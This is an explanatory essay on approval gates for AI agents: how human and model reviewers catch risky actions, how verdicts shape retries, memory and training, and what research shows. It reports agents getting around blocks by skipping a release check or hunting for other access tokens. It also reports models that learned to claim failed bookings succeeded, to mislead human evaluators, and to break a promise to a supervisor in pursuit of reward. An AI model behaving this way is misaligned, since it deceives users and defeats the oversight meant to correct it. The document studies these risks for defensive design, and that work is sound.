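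This is good evidence that auto mode protects people better than inattentive clicking does. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike a plausible-looking `DELETE` with a faulty pattern. Anthropic, which sells the product, doesn't report how often auto mode and the testers wrongly rejected ordinary requests in the sessions.

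Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

The information a reviewer receives can matter as much as who the reviewer is. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each command in an isolated environment and showed a model reviewer what had changed before keeping or reversing the result. In tasks where an ordinary command started a program that damaged files, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode's usual review, compared with 6.9% when the reviewer saw the effects. An OpenAI model acted as the reviewer in both cases, so 62.7% isn't auto mode's normal error rate.

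In one of these tasks, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. The report from the trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the change. A trial run like this would work for deleting test accounts but not for sending an email.

### Combining a model with a person

Anthropic's study also allows a rough comparison of ways to combine human and automated review. The table assumes that neither reviewer would change a verdict after seeing the other's.

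| Arrangement | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| Model alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| Model first, with a person deciding on whatever it flags | 137 (13.0%) |
| Person first, with the model checking what they approve | 943 (89.6%) |
| Both must approve | 943 (89.6%) |

Sending only doubtful cases to a person saves the most time, but the model's flags are wasted if the person approves the actions anyway. The person never sees the 116 commands that the model wrongly allowed, and approves most of the commands it flagged. Yan's participants likewise approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model referred to them. A warning that explains the model's concern might make people more careful. Auto mode avoids much of the problem by blocking flagged actions itself and asking the user only after repeated blocks.

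A company could replace auto mode's reasoning step with a person who approves or blocks each action the fast filter flags. On Anthropic's 52 cases, the filter flagged 93.4% of the overreach and the full system stopped 83%. To match the full system, the person would need to catch about 89% of the flagged overreach and also answer about 850 needless requests per 10,000 actions.

If the person decides first and the model checks their approvals, the model can correct many of their mistakes. But the person still has to read every request, and may take less care knowing that another check follows.

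Requiring approval from both a person and an automated reviewer stops the same commands, as long as neither verdict influences the other. The advantage is that a company can have the two judge separately, so that neither relies on the other.

A second check adds less when it makes the same errors as the first, as with two human reviewers. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their errors had been independent, the two together would have stopped about 953 commands instead of 943. When a person has the final say on flagged actions, shared errors matter less than the person's willingness to overrule a correct warning.

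Requiring a second approval also adds false rejections. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models on 1,215 requests for access to data and other resources. The most accurate model alone approved only one of 448 forbidden requests. Requiring a second model's approval prevented that error but led to the rejection of 171 more legitimate requests. Adding the most accurate model to a much weaker one prevented 260 of the weaker model's 261 wrong approvals and led to the rejection of only eight more legitimate requests. A second check is therefore most useful when the first wrongly approves many requests and the second is accurate.

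People may also be more useful earlier in the task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but reviewing a plan gives the user a chance to state the limits that Yang and colleagues found important. The model could then check each action against those limits.

Anthropic says auto mode is not "a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Even after the August study, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study doesn't contradict this advice, because it tested people clicking through requests in somebody else's project. If the owner of the customer table has time to read the 312 addresses, she may know which belong to customers. Auto mode would receive only the command and the request. If nobody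 can restore the records, the company should require her approval as well as the model's.

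## How a verdict changes the agent's later attempts

When the support lead refuses the £240 refund email, she stops that email and also influences what the agent proposes next. Suppose she refuses it because the company already refunded this client £60 on Monday, which leaves only £180 to pay. Her verdict can have an effect on three time scales:

- Within the run, the refusal enters the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step. The agent then drafts another email to the same client.
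- Across runs, the company's software can save the refusal as a note in the agent's memory, or somebody can turn it into a new instruction or a standing rule. It then affects emails to other clients.
- Across model versions, a developer can use the email and the verdict as training data. The next model may then write differently for every company that uses it.

A wrong approval can spread in the same way. If the support lead approves the £240 by mistake, one client receives £60 too much. If the approval is then saved as a note that such emails are fine, the company may overpay every client who has already had a partial refund.

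### What a "no", a reason and an edit tell the agent

The support lead can respond to the draft in several ways, which give the agent different amounts of information:

| Her response | What the agent can work out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Something about this email was unacceptable | The agent apologises more warmly and promises £240 again |
| "No, we refunded £60 on Monday" | The amount ignored an earlier payment | The agent corrects the amount but repeats another mistake that she hadn't mentioned |
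| She changes £240 to £180 | The exact amount she accepts for this client | The agent takes £60, or a quarter, off the next client's refund |

If the support lead only rejects a draft, the agent has to guess what was wrong with it. An edit lets the software send her version without asking the agent to try again. A reason is more useful for later emails, because "subtract earlier refunds" also applies to clients whose amounts are different. She could give both an edit and a reason, which would take a few more seconds.

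A reason can also mislead the agent if it describes a symptom rather than the problem itself. If she writes "too much money for one email", the agent might propose two emails of £120 each. Each email would satisfy her stated objection, but the client would still receive £60 too much.

Agents sometimes work around an obstacle instead of solving the problem behind it. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent that couldn't log in began searching files for other access tokens. When auto mode blocks an action, it therefore returns an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. The agent may not follow that instruction, so the limit on repeated denials remains as a backstop.

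### The cost of retries

Each retry gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer misses 24% of bad proposals, about the rate for the ledger screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If the agent makes n bad attempts and the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.24)ⁿ

The chance that at least one bad proposal is approved is 24% for one attempt, 42% for two and 56% for three. With the short prompt, where reviewers missed 55% of bad proposals, the chance over three attempts is 91%. A catch rate measured on single proposals can therefore make an approval gate look much safer than it is when the agent is allowed to keep trying. To keep the risk over three attempts at 24%, the reviewer would have to miss only about 9% of bad proposals.

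Real attempts aren't independent. A support lead who has just refused £240 will probably notice if the next draft promises £240 again. If she always reached the same verdict on the same mistake, retries would add no risk, and the figure would stay at 24%. But the agent usually changes something. It may remove the detail that made her suspicious but leave the underlying error, which makes the second draft harder to judge. She may also be less careful by the third request, when a client is waiting and most of the email is familiar.

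Retries can also help, because the agent may fix the error. The table shows the chance that a bad email gets through within three attempts under different assumptions. In each case, the reviewer approves any corrected draft. All the figures except the 24% are invented.

| After a refusal | Chance that a bad email gets through |
|---|---|
| Every retry is still bad | 56% |
| Half of retries are still bad | 37% |
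| One retry in ten is still bad | 26% |
| Half of retries are still bad, and the reviewer misses 48% of those | 47% |

A clear reason helps if it moves the agent from the second row to the third. It is harmful if the agent uses it mainly to write a more convincing draft, as in the last row. Nobody has measured which effect is larger at an approval gate. Most experiments count reviewers' verdicts on separate proposals and do not let an agent respond to a refusal.

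The software can reduce the risk by showing the reviewer the refused draft beside the new one, with the differences marked. She can then see at once if the greeting has changed but the £240 hasn't. After two or three refusals, the software should stop the agent or ask the support lead to write the email herself.

### What carries over to the next run

When the run ends, the agent normally loses its context, so it will repeat the mistake in the next refund email unless the company preserves the correction. The company could save a note in the agent's memory or add it to the agent's standing instructions: "Before promising a refund, subtract any earlier refunds on the same order." Or it could program the gate to compare the promised amount with the company's accounts and block any email that promises more than the client is owed.

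A note or an instruction can cover cases that are hard to express in code, but the model may not follow it, as happened with the instructions to wait for approval described earlier. The programmed check runs every time, though it covers only the error it was written to catch. The company should use the check for this mistake, because the mistake can be defined exactly and the support lead would no longer have to remember Monday's payment.

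Approvals need more care than refusals when software turns them into lasting permission. When the support lead approves a £180 refund email to one client, she accepts that amount, recipient and set of facts, but does not judge refund emails to be safe in general. A saved note should therefore record what she approved and why, and the company should be able to find and delete the note if the approval turns out to be wrong.

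### Predicting what a user would decide

A system can also learn from past verdicts to answer new requests itself. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this on decisions about sharing personal data by asking 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For a request such as booking a flight, participants decided whether the assistant could give a tool their passport details or travel dates. They could decide for that occasion only, or tell the assistant to always or never share the item.

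The prediction system combined two methods. The first was a language model given the user's earlier decisions, age group, education, experience of AI and attitude to privacy. The second was collaborative filtering, which shopping sites use to recommend products. It found people who had made similar choices and used their answers where the user's own were missing.

| Earlier requests available for each user | Decisions predicted correctly | Refused requests that the system would have granted |
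|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Giving the model a few earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Without this history, it was slightly less accurate than a system that approved every request. Such a system would have been right 69% of the time, because users had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 permissions in the test, but it would also have shared everything that users wanted to withhold.

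When the system answered only the requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered just 26% of requests. A company could automate those and send the rest, which would include many of the important ones, to the user. The system predicted decisions about fitness goals perfectly but was right about payment details only 59% of the time. Most of its errors on payment details were refusals to share information that users were willing to share.

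Wu and colleagues scored only "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the one-off answers that people may have given when they were unsure. This made the test easier than real use in one respect. The decisions also concerned imaginary data sharing, so the accuracy figures may not apply to sending an email or deleting records.

A more basic problem with using such a system as a safeguard is that it predicts what a user would decide, which may differ from what the user should decide. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some data, they shared the data about 78% of the time, and a system that predicted their decisions perfectly would make the same mistake.

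### How careless approvals could stop the questions

A routing rule that learns from verdicts is most likely to go wrong when the reviewer misses many harmful actions. Suppose a router stops sending refund emails to the support lead for review once it predicts that she will approve more than 99% of them. As in the earlier example, 2% of the emails are harmful and each harmful one costs $2,000. For simplicity, suppose also that she never refuses a good email.

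If she catches every harmful email, she approves 98% of emails, and the router keeps requesting her approval. If she catches only 45% of the harmful ones, she approves 99.1%, so the router stops requesting it, even though the emails are just as dangerous. All the harmful emails then go out, which raises the expected loss from $22 per email to $40.

The mistake also tends to last. Once the router stops sending requests to the support lead, no new refusals can correct it. If an update makes the agent worse, the router gets no verdicts that would show the decline. Needless refusals could keep the requests coming, but only by accident, since a false rejection rate of 5% would keep the approval rate well below 99%.

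Approval rates that rise over time, as in the study of code reviews on GitHub, create the same difficulty. They could rise because agents improve or because reviewers become less careful, and a router would ask for approval less often in either case. To tell which is happening, a company would need to keep sending a random share of the "safe" actions to a careful reviewer and check the results against other records. It should never let a learned router waive approval for irreversible actions.

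### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless approval could also make future agents harder to oversee. Developers commonly train language models with human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by signals such as how many users disapprove. The argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers get tired and start to approve proposals because the explanations sound fluent and confident.
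2. A developer treats these approvals as evidence of success and trains the next model to earn more of them.
3. The new model produces confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. Reviewers find these proposals even harder to scrutinise, so they approve more of them, and the cycle repeats.

This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever an agent is trained to get approval but the real goal is a correct action that somebody has checked. Mitchell and colleagues write that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They present the loop as a possibility and did not test it.

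The quantities from the cost rule show why the loop is plausible. Suppose training gives the model one point for each approved action and none for a refused one. A good action earns 1 − f points on average, where f is the false rejection rate. A bad action earns 1 − r, where r is the catch rate. The advantage of proposing a good action is therefore:

(1 − f) − (1 − r) = r − f

With a perfect reviewer, good actions have a full-point advantage over bad ones. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the advantage would have been 0.62 points with the ledger and 0.37 with the short prompt. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the advantage is zero, and training no longer favours good actions.

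The model can also gain those points without improving its actions. If it disguises a bad action so well that the reviewer treats it like a good one, the reward rises by the same amount, r − f. Approval alone rewards both changes equally, so which one the model learns depends partly on which is easier to learn.

### An agent that learned to hide failed bookings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes the closest experiment to an agent that learns from its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users.

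In one task, a user asked the agent to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool's response and tended to rate the agent poorly if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the agent began to report that failed bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if the attempt had never happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

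Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. After this, the agent no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had more difficulty recognising this behaviour. The trained models scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the change.

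In a separate task, the users talked to the model about personal problems. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, yet the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage only them. An agent at an approval gate might similarly learn to behave well for careful reviewers and badly for careless ones. A company that looked only at its average results could miss this.

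These experiments show that a model can learn to exploit flawed ratings, but not how often real users would give them, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The ratings also came after the agent had acted. The lie about a booking would have been easier to catch at a gate that displayed the tool's error message.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

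In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to measure the effect of training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a model to score well with a second model that imitates human judgements. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

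| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, scored by a model of judgements on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, scored on the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

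Evaluators approved more of the trained models' work, although it was correct hardly more often. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented evidence that sounded more relevant, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

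This experiment had serious flaws, so it supports the third step in Mitchell and colleagues' argument less strongly than it appears to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. (Carroll also worked on the booking study.) The trained model often couldn't find the right answer, and the models that supplied its reward never saw the passages, so it had little to learn except how to sound right.

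When Chandna and colleagues repeated the first of the three settings with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the model that supplied the reward, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passages accounted for most of the improvement. They found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation.

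The corrected result weakens the claim that ordinary training with human feedback makes models misleading. It also suggests that the danger is greatest when the reward doesn't depend on the facts, because such a reward can favour a convincing answer over a correct one. Many approval screens also leave out the facts. If a reviewer sees only the text of the `DELETE` command, training on her approvals would reward commands that look sensible, regardless of which customers they select.

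Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and write that optimising for user feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by paid annotators, which Wen and colleagues set out to study. An employee who approves her own agent's actions is closer to a user than to an annotator.

### Models that follow what they think earns a reward

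Besides learning particular tricks, a trained model might act on its beliefs about how someone will score it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training.

This tendency is hard to observe directly. If the grader, the automated process that scores the model, rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that aims for a high score behave the same. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies on invented documents. The first copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

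Both copies then faced the same test. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

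The late version's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, the model's choices changed much less during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

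The results come from a single training run in which software assigned the scores, and the invented documents may have had unintended effects on the model. Still, the results suggest that training can teach a model to pursue a high score in general. If such a model believed that its score depended on a reviewer's approval, it might try to win approval even when it knew that the user wanted something else. This last point is an inference, since Højmark and colleagues didn't test human reviewers.

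### Which steps have evidence

No experiment has followed the whole loop, from a tired reviewer's approvals to a new agent that is better at obtaining them.

| Step | Shown for approvals of agents' actions? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve many bad actions | Yes | The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues |
| Reviewers become less careful as requests accumulate | Yes, in a coding exercise | Anthropic's August study of professional testers |
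| Careless approvals teach a router to stop asking | No | Inferred from how such a router would work |
| Training on flawed feedback teaches an agent to hide failures | No | Williams and colleagues, with simulated users' ratings |
| Training makes wrong work more convincing to people | No | Wen and colleagues, for answers and programs, with a disputed set-up |
| Training makes a model follow what it thinks earns a reward | No | Højmark and colleagues, with an automated grader |
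| More convincing agents make reviewers less careful, and the loop repeats | No | Mitchell and colleagues' argument |

Claims about effects within a run need less evidence because the mechanism can be observed directly. The agent receives the refusal and makes another proposal, which the reviewer may wrongly approve.

### Ways to break the loop

A developer can audit approvals before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues accept training on human preferences only if somebody checks the approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent. One such measure could be whether reviewers catch planted errors. The developer would discard approvals from sessions in which the reviewer missed them. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's proposals become more confidently worded or easier to skim as reviewers show signs of fatigue, though nobody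 has tested this.

The audit has to be better than the original review. In the booking experiment, the filter removed obvious lies but left subtler persuasion in the training data. An auditor who sees only the refund email that the support lead saw could likewise miss the same errors, so the auditor should also see other information, such as the client's full payment history.

Edits may be better training data than approvals, because the support lead has to read at least part of the email to correct it. But an edit to one sentence doesn't mean the rest was right, since she may fix the greeting without checking the £240.

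Another remedy is to reward the agent for what happened after the action. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct work instead of work that resembled what people approve. The models' work became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. A company could similarly base rewards on a check of each refund against its accounts at the end of the month, or on whether anyone had to restore a deleted customer record.

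The company has to choose these outcomes carefully. A client will probably complain about receiving £60 too little but may not complain about receiving £60 too much, so training the agent to minimise complaints would teach it to overpay. Damage from a bad deletion may take months to appear, and by then the developer may have trained several new models.

The simplest protection is to keep the approver's verdicts out of training. The support lead's verdict then decides only whether the email goes out, and the developer trains the model on other data. The developer loses an easy source of feedback, but training no longer rewards the model for writing a more persuasive email.

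This separation is easy to undermine. If the developer tests two new models and releases the one whose actions users approve more often, approval influences the next version even though it never entered the training data. The agent can also learn from refusals during a run, so the company still needs to limit retries. And a model that already pursues rewards might have no information about the separation. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader, and those beliefs came from false documents.
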